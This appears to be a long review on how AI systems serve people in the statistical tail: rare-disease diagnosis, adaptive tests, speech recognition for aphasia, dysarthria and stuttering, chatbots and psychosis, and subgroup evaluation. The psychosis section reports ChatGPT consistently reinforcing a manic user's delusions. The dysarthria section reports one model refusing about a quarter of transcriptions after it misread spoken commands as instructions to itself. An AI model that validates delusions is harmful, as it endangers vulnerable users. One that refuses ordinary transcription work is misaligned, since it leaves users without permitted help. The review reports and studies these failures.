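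The liteOdyssey experiment is better evidence because it used the same patients throughout. On diseases with no Orphanet link, access to databases and a good procedure raised the lenient score from 10.7% to 60.7%, about the same as for the whole collection. The diseases were just as rare as before, so something other than rarity must have caused most of the original errors. Most likely, GPT-5.4 had learned too little about these diseases in training, since rare diseases tend to have few papers about them.

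Training a model on more cases may not fill that gap. In the meta-analysis, a small model trained to diagnose rare diseases scored 47.6% on diseases in its training data but only 7.0% on others. A system that looked up information scored 13.8% on those other diseases.

Missing knowledge is only part of the problem. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) tested six models on 10,892 diseases. The best model recalled more than 60% of the known links between diseases and genes, but the models were poor at listing each disease's exact symptoms. Even so, a conventional ranking program did nearly as well with the models' symptom lists as with lists from experts. The models did worse when they had to make the diagnosis themselves. They seem to have been unable to use all they knew when comparing one patient with thousands of diseases.

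Some patients are also unusual among people with the same rare disease, because their symptoms and test results don't match the textbook description. In the Boston hospital records, the models usually found the disease when the patient's findings closely matched Orphanet's description and missed it when the findings were ambiguous or unusual for that disease. Looking up a better description helps less with these patients, because the description doesn't fit them.

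### Patients whom specialists could not diagnose

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network is an American programme for patients whose doctors have not been able to diagnose them. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues tested liteOdyssey on 515 of its patients, all of whom the network had eventually diagnosed. They adapted the procedure to unusual cases and ran it on GPT-5.3, an earlier model. liteOdyssey ranked the right disease first for 20.4% of patients, compared with 16.7% for GPT-5.3 alone, and in the top five for 31.8%, compared with 25.6%.

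The gain of about four points is much smaller than the 33-point gain on published cases. Part of the difference could be because some of the published-case gain may have come from finding the original reports. But these patients were also much harder to diagnose, and the model and procedure were different. Physicians who reviewed a sample without knowing which system produced each answer agreed that liteOdyssey did better. It still failed to identify the exact disease for about two-thirds of the patients.

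OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study of 376 patients who had no diagnosis. Researchers at OpenAI, Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital gave the model o3 Deep Research each patient's findings and a filtered table of genetic variants. The model proposed an explanation, which at least two team members reviewed. A finding counted as a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory confirmed it.

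The process led to diagnoses for 18 patients, or 4.8%. The rate was 10% for children with neurodevelopmental conditions and 1% for children who had died suddenly and unexpectedly. Someone else had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but they were missing from the records the team reviewed. The other 11 represent 2.9% of the patients. In one child with early psychosis, the model inferred that a piece of chromosome 22 was missing, although the table did not list the deletion. It had linked poor-quality readings on that chromosome with the child's heart, immune and developmental problems. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion.

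The model had found the right gene and variant in 48 of 51 cases with known answers, in both of two runs. Nobody knows how many of the unsolved cases had an answer in the data, so the drop from 94% to 4.8% doesn't mean the model failed on nearly all of them. Some patients may not have a single-gene disease, and the study did not systematically look for several kinds of genetic change. The researchers also did not measure how much time experts spent on false leads. They had no comparison group in which specialists looked again without AI, so some of the 18 diagnoses might have come from newer medical knowledge alone.

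ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) leaves out most of this context. It reports that researchers reviewed the data of 18 patients, which makes it look as if the model solved every case. The article is more informative about why a diagnosis matters to patients. Kyra, one of the patients, began to lose muscle strength at nine and learned the cause shortly before her 28th birthday. Her disease has no cure, but she told ABC News, "At the very least it's nice to have a name."

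### Microsoft's test on very hard cases

Most of these studies give the model all the information at the start, but a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that works through a case in steps. It uses several AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh the value of each test against its cost. Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), presented the system as progress towards AI that outperforms doctors.

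*"Better than doctors"* (Park, 2026), a Korean report in iNews24, gives results for 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI system MAI-DxO was right in 83% of them. General physicians were right in 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

In a 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO scored 85.5% and 21 physicians averaged 20%. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that the physicians had worked without textbooks or colleagues. The newer study partly answers this objection. Reference materials raised the physicians' score by 14 points, but it was still 47 points below MAI-DxO's. The physicians still had no specialist colleagues to consult, and Park notes that hospitals normally send cases like these to specialists or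 teams. The comparison is fair to a general physician working alone, but it doesn't show that MAI-DxO beats the doctors who would handle these cases in practice.

A case can also be hard to diagnose without involving a rare disease. Reese and colleagues describe two cases from the same journal, a heart attack associated with pregnancy and an infection of an artificial blood vessel by common bacteria. Both conditions can be hard to recognise, but neither is as rare as a genetic disease with a handful of published cases. The 83% is therefore strong evidence about difficult diagnosis but weaker evidence about very rare disease.

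The journal picks its cases to be instructive, so they are also a poor guide to how often unusual diagnoses are correct. A system that readily suggests rare explanations will do well on such cases but could send many ordinary patients for needless tests. The emergency cases are a better check for this problem, and the system kept its lead on them. However, EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish whether patients fared better. Microsoft is now working with a Boston hospital to study the system with real patients.

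### Finding patients nobody suspects

A patient with an unrecognised rare disease first has to reach the right doctor. *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that 73% of patients with rare diseases had at least one misdiagnosis and that the average delay was 4.7 years. The study had 14 language models choose which of 30 specialties a patient should see first. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate, at 71.4%. On a subset of 78 published cases, the models averaged 59.8%, three nurses 49.1% and three computer science graduates 45.7%. The nurses had no special training in rare diseases, and their small lead over the graduates, who had no medical training, suggests that they are a weak standard for judging the models. Every patient in the study had a rare disease, so it could not measure how often a model would send someone with a common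 illness to the wrong clinic.

ThinkRare, developed at a Canadian children's hospital, is a program that searches patient records for signs of undiagnosed rare diseases. It has led to 21 new diagnoses, with a success rate of 70%, according to the medical journal JMIR (2026). Those figures imply that about 30 patients had follow-up tests, but they don't show how many patients with rare diseases the program missed.

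A 70% success rate is possible even though each rare disease affects few people, because ThinkRare screens for many of them. For a disease that affects one person in 50,000, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 117,000 to reach a probability of 70%. Reese and colleagues estimate that between 3.5% and 8% of people have a rare disease of some kind. If the share is 5%, a likelihood ratio of about 44 is enough to reach a 70% probability that a patient has one. Evidence far too weak to identify the disease can therefore still justify referring the patient to a geneticist.

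## People with unusual cognitive profiles

A cognitive profile is the pattern of a person's mental abilities, such as memory, reading, arithmetic and attention. It is unusual if the abilities are very uneven, if some are exceptionally high or low, or if the person expresses them in uncommon ways. For example, a student may solve hard number puzzles but read slowly, and someone who stutters may have a clear answer but need time to say it.

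An unusual cognitive profile is not a defect. Whittaker and colleagues contrast the medical model of disability, which attributes the problem to the person, with the social model, which attributes it to surroundings and attitudes that exclude them. They also mention the criticism that the social model can understate real difficulties, such as chronic pain.

### How an adaptive test estimates ability

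An adaptive test is a computer test that picks each question according to the answers so far. Many such tests use item response theory, a family of models for scoring tests. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the chance P of a right answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A person has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when their ability equals its difficulty. The chance falls to 12% if the question is two points above their ability and rises to 88% if it is two points below.

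The test typically starts with a question of medium difficulty. After each answer, the computer finds the ability level, θ, that best explains all the answers so far, then picks a question of about that difficulty, because one that the person is almost certain to get right or wrong would add little information. The standard error of the estimate is 1 / √ΣP(1 − P), where P is the person's probability of answering each question correctly. Forty well-matched questions contribute 0.25 each to the sum, which gives a standard error of about 0.3.

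All of this assumes that a single number, θ, describes the person. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) sets out the usual assumption that a person's answers are independent given θ. An uneven profile violates this assumption because, even for a given θ, getting one question right predicts success on others of the same kind.

Suppose a test mixes word questions and number questions, and a student has an ability of 2 with words and −2 with numbers. On questions of difficulty 0, she gets about 18 of 20 word questions right and 2 of 20 number questions. Her total is 20 out of 40, so the test estimates her ability as 0, with a standard error of 0.3. A student who is average at both gets the same result. Her estimate is wrong by two points on each skill, more than six times its standard error. Because the estimate stays near 0, the test never gives her the harder word questions that would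 show how able she is with words.

Time limits can cause a similar error. Trewin and colleagues point out that a rigid limit makes a student who processes information slowly look less capable. They also cite an Idaho court case about people with cognitive and learning disabilities whose healthcare benefits were cut based on what Trewin and colleagues call biased AI.

### Person-fit statistics

A person-fit statistic measures how surprising someone's pattern of answers is, given their estimated ability. In this example, Ana and Ben each answer six questions.

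| Difficulty | Chance of a right answer if θ = 0 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 92% | right | wrong |
| −1.5 | 82% | right | wrong |
| −0.5 | 62% | right | wrong |
| 0.5 | 38% | wrong | right |
| 1.5 | 18% | wrong | right |
| 2.5 | 8% | wrong | right |

Ana and Ben both have an estimated ability of 0, because each got three answers right and the Rasch model's estimate depends only on that number. But a person with that ability would produce Ana's pattern of answers 22% of the time and Ben's about once in 37,000 attempts.

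One of the most popular person-fit statistics, l_z, puts this on a standard scale:

l_z = Σ(X − P)w / √(Σw²P(1 − P)), where w = log(P / (1 − P))

X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model fits, l_z averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Wrong answers to easy questions and right answers to hard ones push it below zero. Ana's value is 1.0 and Ben's is −6.0, so Ben's score is not a reliable measure of his ability. Milder unevenness can go undetected. A student who got the first, third and fifth questions right would have an l_z of −1.3, above the −1.64 cut-off that flags the lowest 5%.

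Sinharay explains a technical reason why the statistic flags too few people. The formula needs a person's true ability, but testers have only an estimate based on the same answers. This makes l_z vary less than the standard scale assumes, even on long tests. If its real standard deviation were 0.8, a cut-off meant to flag 5% of ordinary test-takers would flag only 2%. A correction published in 2001 deals with this on long tests. (It makes no difference to Ana and Ben, because the difficulties are symmetrical around their estimate.)

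A low person-fit value also does not show why someone's answers are unusual. Sinharay notes that testers use person-fit statistics to look for fraud and careless answers. *TopicResponse* (2016), which describes a related statistic, gives the pattern 111001, where 1 is a right answer, as an example of a lucky guess. But the last right answer could equally come from a real strength, and treating the pattern as evidence of cheating would then punish someone for an uneven profile.

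Adaptive tests make the problem harder to detect. The weight w is zero when the chance of a right answer is 50%, and an adaptive test picks questions close to that point. The student who is good with words and poor with numbers could answer all forty questions without providing much information for l_z. Scoring the two kinds of question separately would reveal her profile, but testers can do this only if they know which abilities to separate.

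### Invented text in Whisper transcripts

Software can also misrepresent people by getting their words wrong. Aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke, makes it harder to express oneself in speech. Dysarthria affects control of the muscles used in speaking and can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). People who stutter may repeat sounds, stretch them or get stuck before a word. Dysarthria and stuttering can leave a person's thinking unaffected.

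*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's speech recognition system, Whisper, on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia. In spring 2023, about 1.4% of Whisper's transcripts included phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for people without it. One speaker trailed off with "Cinderella danced with the prince and…", and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up health problem.

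Pauses seem to explain part of the gap. On average, 41% of a recording from someone with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for speakers without aphasia. In an analysis that controlled for pauses and word count, aphasia no longer had a statistically significant effect. The true rates of invented text may be higher for both groups, because the researchers looked for text that changed between two runs and would have missed invented text that was the same both times.

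Whisper soon improved. In December 2023, it invented text in only 12 of the 187 recordings that had caused the problem. Nine of the 12 were from people with aphasia. Chance cannot explain a drop that large, because 83% of the earlier transcripts of these recordings contained invented text. Systems from five other companies invented nothing on the same recordings. But Koenecke and colleagues had selected recordings on which Whisper failed, so this doesn't show how often the other systems fail on other recordings.

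*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that Whisper still writes sentences for audio with no speech in it, and warns that developers have trained other systems on Whisper's transcripts. A modified version, described in *CrisperWhisper* (2024), produced no harmful made-up text on the aphasia recordings but got stuck in repetitive loops on ten of them. Its developers removed the loops by deleting any word shorter than 50 milliseconds.

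### Error rates for aphasia and dysarthria

The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

Word error rate, a measure of speech recognition accuracy, counts word errors and ignores meaning. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking "how do you spell exercise". The transcript "how do you feel exercise" has an error rate of 20%, while "how to spell exercise" has an error rate of 40%, even though it keeps the meaning.

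*Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) reports that Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 38.4% for people with aphasia, compared with 25.0% for people without it. The paper's own system lowered these rates to 24.5% and 12.0%, but the gap between the groups barely changed. Error rates for individuals with aphasia ranged from 1.3% to 54.9%, so the average is a poor guide to how well the system would serve any one of them. *AS-ASR* (2025) trained a very small version of Whisper on aphasic speech and still found error rates of 43% to 45% on such speech, compared with 11.6% on fluent talks.

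Added data has helped people with dysarthria much more. Until 2023, the largest suitable public collection in English held 22 hours of speech from 16 people. For a 2025 competition, the Speech Accessibility Project gave teams recordings from a collection of about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The best system had an error rate of 8.1% on speakers who were not in its training data, compared with 17.8% for an unmodified Whisper model. The winners started from a different model from Whisper, so the data may not account for the whole improvement.

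Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, provide a cleaner comparison using the same project's data. Of 25 existing systems, the best had an error rate of 13.4%. After the researchers trained one model, Voxtral, on dysarthric speech, its error rate on speakers it had not been trained on fell from 13.9% to 6.7%. A weaker model, Gemma, improved from 30.2% to 20.4%.

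Training on speech from people with one condition may help people with another. Parkinson's disease accounted for 73% of the competition's training data by duration, yet error rates fell further for speakers with ALS. Their error rate fell from 16.9% to an average of 7.4% with the top five systems, while for speakers with Parkinson's it fell from 17.1% to 10.1%. Zheng and colleagues suggest this may be because the ALS speakers in the test varied less from one another.

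These averages do not cover the people whose speech is hardest to recognise. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on speakers with different degrees of dysarthria. The leading services had error rates of about 1% to 2% on mild dysarthria, but every service exceeded 51% on severe dysarthria. The exact error rate for severe dysarthria is uncertain because only four of the eight speakers had it, but the difference is too large to ignore. Moure and colleagues' data included only 21 recordings from people with severe impairment, so the gains from training may not extend to this group.

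### Telling a model about the speaker

A listener who knows that someone has dysarthria can adjust to it. To test whether AI models could do the same, Moure and colleagues gave ten of them the speaker's diagnosis and a clinician's description of their speech. This made almost no difference to some models and made others worse. One model, which had refused to transcribe 2.4% of recordings, refused about 24% once it had the description. It often treated a spoken command as an instruction to itself and declined to carry it out.

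In further tests on Voxtral and Gemma, a description of the wrong speaker worked about as well as a description of the right speaker. This remained largely true after the researchers trained the models on such descriptions.

The trained models seemed to benefit from descriptions on the hardest recordings, where error rates fell by 9 to 12 percentage points. Some of that gain is probably not real, because the researchers defined a hard recording as one on which the model without descriptions had done badly, and some of those failures would have been bad luck that a second attempt would not repeat. For now, the evidence is stronger for using recordings of similar speech than for supplying a written diagnosis. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes earlier work in which systems fitted to a single speaker can do better still.

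### What counts as an error when someone stutters

If a person says "I I want to um go", a transcript could keep every sound or give only the intended sentence. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 systems against both kinds of transcript, using 3,430 recordings of people who stutter. Results for three of the systems show that the choice of transcript matters.

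| System | Error rate against intended words | Error rate against words as spoken |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% | 25.0% |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% | 17.2% |

Canary and Whisper use the words they have already transcribed to predict the next one, which tends to smooth out repetitions. The CTC system relies more on the sound at each moment and keeps more of the repetitions. Someone dictating an email would probably prefer the first kind, and a speech therapist the second. The study did not test fluent speakers, so it does not show how much of the error comes from stuttering.

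Smoothing can also change the message. In one recording, Canary transcribed "bureaucratic stuff" as "your bureaucratic self", which is fluent but wrong. *Cripping AI* (2026) objects to captioning systems that remove stuttered speech by default, and argues that developers should aim for the speaker's comfort and dignity instead of fluency. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 70 people, including adults who stutter and speech therapists, and found that research priorities often differ from what respondents need. Letting speakers choose the kind of transcript they get would settle much of the disagreement.

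### Autistic people and software that reads emotion

Emotion recognition software estimates what people feel from their faces, voices or movements. Developers often train it on recordings labelled by other people. If the labellers misread autistic people's expressions, the software will repeat their mistakes, and training it on more recordings labelled in the same way will not fix this. A fair test would compare the software's output with what autistic people say they were feeling.

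Trewin and colleagues point out that hiring systems that score video interviews could reject autistic applicants who avoid eye contact. A participant at their workshop had seen a dishevelled man pacing and muttering in an airport lounge. Security software might classify him as a threat, though he could be autistic, anxious or afraid of flying. These risks are plausible, but their paper gives no error rates for them.

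Human judgement can be unfair too. Trewin and colleagues cite a field experiment in which employers gave 26% fewer positive responses to applications that disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome (now usually diagnosed as autism), although neither was likely to affect productivity in the job. Software that ignored such information could, in principle, be fairer than those employers.

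The workshop's participants, who had a range of disabilities, also saw possible benefits. Developers could train security software to treat hand flapping and pacing as normal behaviour. Other AI tools could help nonspeaking people tell a doctor about pain, or adapt lessons to the way a student learns.

A text chatbot avoids some of the risks because it receives no eye contact, facial expression or tone of voice. But preference training favours what most raters like, and if they like hints and figures of speech, the chatbot's replies may confuse someone who reads them literally.

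### Chatbots and users in psychosis or mania

A person in psychosis loses touch with reality and may have delusions, which are firmly held false beliefs. Mania is a period of extreme energy and confidence that can include delusions. Both can make a usually helpful chatbot reply dangerous. Most people with a new business idea may want encouragement, but it can strengthen a delusion in someone who is manic. A safety rater who knows nothing about the user may approve the same reply in both cases.

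*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and later turned to it for personal advice. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which he thought would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He was admitted to a psychiatric ward. Seven months after his discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

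Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case shows that ChatGPT reinforced the man's beliefs, but he might have become ill without it. Mania often first appears in early adulthood, and heavy chatbot use could be an early symptom as well as a cause.

Other accounts describe the same pattern of reinforcement. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis that found chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs, some of them dangerous. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* presents users' own accounts of delusions involving ChatGPT. Because these sources start with people who had delusions, they can't show how common the problem is among all users.

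"AI psychosis" has become a popular name for such cases. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. This suggests that people in a first episode may be especially vulnerable, but only if first episodes are less common among the centre's other psychosis patients. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) describes psychologists' efforts to secure safeguards for vulnerable users.

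### OpenAI's estimate of how many users are affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. At that size, 0.07% is about 560,000 people, still too few to affect ChatGPT's average performance. After OpenAI called such cases "extremely rare", critics in a MyJoyOnline report also pointed out that a small percentage of users can be a large number of people.

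The estimate could be far too high because OpenAI's detection system produces false alarms, a problem the company acknowledges and compares to testing for a rare disease. Suppose the true share is 0.03%, or 240,000 people, and the system catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other users. It would then flag 0.074% of users, close to the published 0.07%, and two-thirds of those flagged would be false alarms. The estimate could also be too low. If the system raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the true number would be 1.12 million. OpenAI's announcement does not give the system's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't tell which scenario is closer to the truth.

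The figure also doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. Some users would have had psychosis or mania anyway, and the signs in their messages are not a diagnosis. The figure covers a single week, and different people may be affected in other weeks. OpenAI warned that its methods would change and that later figures might not be comparable.

### Whether ChatGPT's replies improved

OpenAI announced the estimate with an update to GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model. The company used three measures of how the update affected conversations about severe mental health symptoms.

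- In real use, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines had become 65% less common than with the August version of GPT-5.
- In a sample of 677, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies than with GPT-4o, an older model.
- On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an automated grader judged 92% of replies acceptable, up from 27% for the August version.

In the last result, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The three reductions differ partly because OpenAI used different comparison models, conversations and judges. OpenAI also picked test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so 8% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. It did not publish that rate, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

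The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of replies. Two people who each rejected half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, so the ratings contain real information, but the clinicians still disagreed a good deal about what a good reply is. In one model reply that OpenAI published, ChatGPT tells a frightened user, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." That avoids confirming the delusion, but whether it helps depends on how a person in that state reacts. OpenAI scored the replies and did not report whether the users got better or sought care.

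## Measuring performance when a group has few members

By OpenAI's estimate, a random sample of 10,000 ChatGPT users would include only about seven who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. When a sample includes so few members of a group, chance has a large effect on any test result for that group.

### What a handful of people can show

A trait that affects one person in 10,000 will turn up about ten times in a random test set of 100,000 people, though five or fifteen would not be surprising. A score based on so few people needs a margin of error. The usual one is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of tests. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, describe a free toolbox for checking medical imaging models group by group. For measures such as accuracy, it uses the Wilson interval:

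(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of people, p is the share the model got right and z is 1.96. A model that gets 18 of 20 people right has a measured accuracy of 90% and an interval of about 70% to 97%. The model could be nearly perfect for the group, or it could get roughly three in ten people wrong.

A perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence that a model works for the whole group. If the model fails a share f of the group, the chance of seeing no failures among n people is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 30 people and a failure rate of 9.5%, that chance is 5%, so a model with no failures in 30 could still fail nearly one person in ten.

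| People tested from the group | 95% interval if the model is right about 90% of them | Failure rate still possible if it never fails | Random test set needed for a 1-in-10,000 trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60–98% | 26% | 100,000 |
| 20 | 70–97% | 14% | 200,000 |
| 30 | 74–97% | 10% | 300,000 |
| 100 | 83–94% | 3% | 1 million |
| 300 | 86–93% | 1% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 88–92% | 0.3% | 10 million |

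Sensitivity is harder still to measure, as the study with a single sick athlete showed, because only people who have the condition count.

### Reporting results for each group

The most direct method is to score the model separately on each group, which requires a record of who belongs to each one. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States. Information on race or ethnicity was reported for fewer than 4% of the devices, and information on age groups for fewer than 19%.

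Testers also need a measure that they can compare across groups. Accuracy is often unsuitable because it depends on how common the condition is in each group. A model with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity classifies 90.5% of people correctly in a group where one in ten is ill, but only 72.5% in a group where half are ill. On a set of skin images, Sutariya and Petersen found significant differences in accuracy between groups but no significant differences in AUC. On chest X-rays, using the same cut-off for all racial groups gave different specificities, again with no significant difference in AUC. The cut-off still affects patients, but a gap like this may call for a different cut-off rather than a new model.

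Even large datasets run short of people once testers divide them into small groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) used more than 250,000 admissions to examine where two models disagreed about critical-care patients, and reports a statistically clear result only for the broad group of patients with heart diagnoses. A smaller group, defined by age as well as heart diagnosis, also scored high, but the estimate was too uncertain to make it a priority.

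### Worst-group accuracy

A developer with results for many groups may want a single number to summarize them. One option is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst, which can be far below the average. In a comparison on skin lesion images, *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one existing method had a balanced accuracy of 68.7%, averaged over seven kinds of lesion, but an accuracy of 26.8% on its worst group.

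Developers can also train a model to do well on its worst-scoring group, but accuracy on that group is a misleading test when groups are small. If a model is 90% accurate for everyone and is tested on 50 groups of 20 people, there is an 89% chance that it will score 75% or lower on at least one group through bad luck alone. The more small groups a tester includes, the lower the worst score tends to be.

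Evaluators usually handle small groups by leaving them out. The measure in *Beyond Metadata* excludes any group below a minimum share of the data, and Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox lets users set a minimum size. This makes the score more reliable, but a model can then have excellent worst-group accuracy while failing everyone in the extreme tail.

Combining traits makes groups small quickly. If three independent traits each affect 5% of people, about 12 people in 100,000 have all three. With a fourth such trait, fewer than one person in 100,000 has all four.

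### When a broad label hides a subtype

Poor performance on a group can also go unnoticed when its members share a label with many others. A test set may record "lung cancer" without specifying the kind, so a model that finds the common kinds and misses a rare one still scores well. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019).

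A clear example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 on those cases and 0.77 on the untreated ones, which most need to be detected because they can be fatal. The model seems to have relied partly on the drain to identify collapsed lungs.

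In a second example, a model found 98.1% of hip fractures but only about 90% of the subtle ones. There were 38 subtle fractures and the model missed about four, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity to them is roughly 76% to 96%. The whole interval is below 98.1%, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden subtypes:

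- An expert can list the subtypes in advance and label them in the test set. This misses any subtype the expert does not think of.
- An expert can look through the model's mistakes for a pattern, which is how the researchers noticed the drains. A rare subtype may produce too few mistakes for anyone to see one.
- A computer can sort the cases into clusters of similar ones and compare error rates. On the collapsed lungs, drains were present in 17% of a high-error cluster and 84% of a low-error one. On another set of X-rays, the clusters barely separated the subtypes that the researchers already knew about.

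### Automatic searches for badly served slices

A slice is a subset of test cases that share some feature, and researchers have developed many programs that search for slices on which a model does badly. Bissoto and colleagues tested one of these programs on a model that looks for enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. The program used the model's predictions, along with a numerical description of each image produced by a separate, general-purpose model, to sort the 22,281 test images into 15 clusters.

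Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, compared with about 80% to 95% across groups based on recorded facts such as age, race and X-ray angle. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the search reveals larger gaps than ordinary group reporting does.

That comparison makes the search look better than it was. In the worst cluster, the model called almost every image positive, so its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 2%. The cluster's accuracy of 61% is therefore roughly the share of its images that showed an enlarged heart. Because the search used the model's predictions to form the clusters, it had partly grouped the images by whether the model called them positive. Positive predictions were a defining feature of three clusters. Without those three clusters, accuracy ranges from 83% to 92%, a narrower spread than across the recorded groups.

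In another cluster, which stood out mostly for high body mass index and male sex, the model found about 10% of the enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. The model's sensitivity also differed by 24 percentage points between two clusters of X-rays showing tubes or other devices. A doctor would have to examine the images to find out why, because the records contained no explanation.

The smallest cluster had 223 images, or 1% of the test set. A trait that affects one person in 10,000 would appear in about two of the images, far too few to form a cluster. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out another weakness of clustering on a model's internal representation of each case. Developers train models to ignore variation that seems irrelevant, so this representation may have lost the feature that the failing cases share.

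Other searches produce readable rules, such as "aged 30 or over and a smoker". *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for rules that pick out people for whom a model's predictions are unusually uncertain. Doctors can easily understand and check such a rule. But the search can use only recorded traits, and it may miss a group for whom the model is confidently wrong.

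### Failures found by chance

A tester who checks many slices will find some that look bad by chance. If a model serves everyone equally well and the tester checks 1,000 slices with a 5% false alarm rate, about 50 will appear to have a problem.

Sutariya and Petersen reduce the number of tests by comparing each group only with its opposite. For example, they would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. For 100 groups, this takes 100 tests instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair. They then apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests rises.

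The correction works, but it makes real failures in small groups harder to detect. For a model that is normally 90% accurate, five errors among 20 people are enough to flag a failure in a single test. With 1,000 tests, it takes ten errors, which is half the group.

Another solution is to search one half of the data for suspicious slices and test them on the other half. The test is fair because the tester has named the slice in advance. But if a slice has only ten people, about five will be left for the test. For very small groups, a search is therefore better for suggesting whom to study next than for proving that a model fails them.

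### When better models do worse

Developers often choose the model with the best average score and expect it to remain the best elsewhere. Across many models, accuracy on familiar data does tend to rise together with accuracy in a new setting, such as another hospital. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for cases where this pattern reverses. Their method, OODSelect, has four steps:

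1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data and measure each one's accuracy there.
2. Run every model on the cases from the new setting and record which ones it gets right.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which the models that score best on familiar data tend to score worst. The computer gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to make the correlation as negative as possible.
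4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

The table shows the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation below −0.3.

| Cases from the new setting | Total | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Tumour slides, first hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
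| Photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, second hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |

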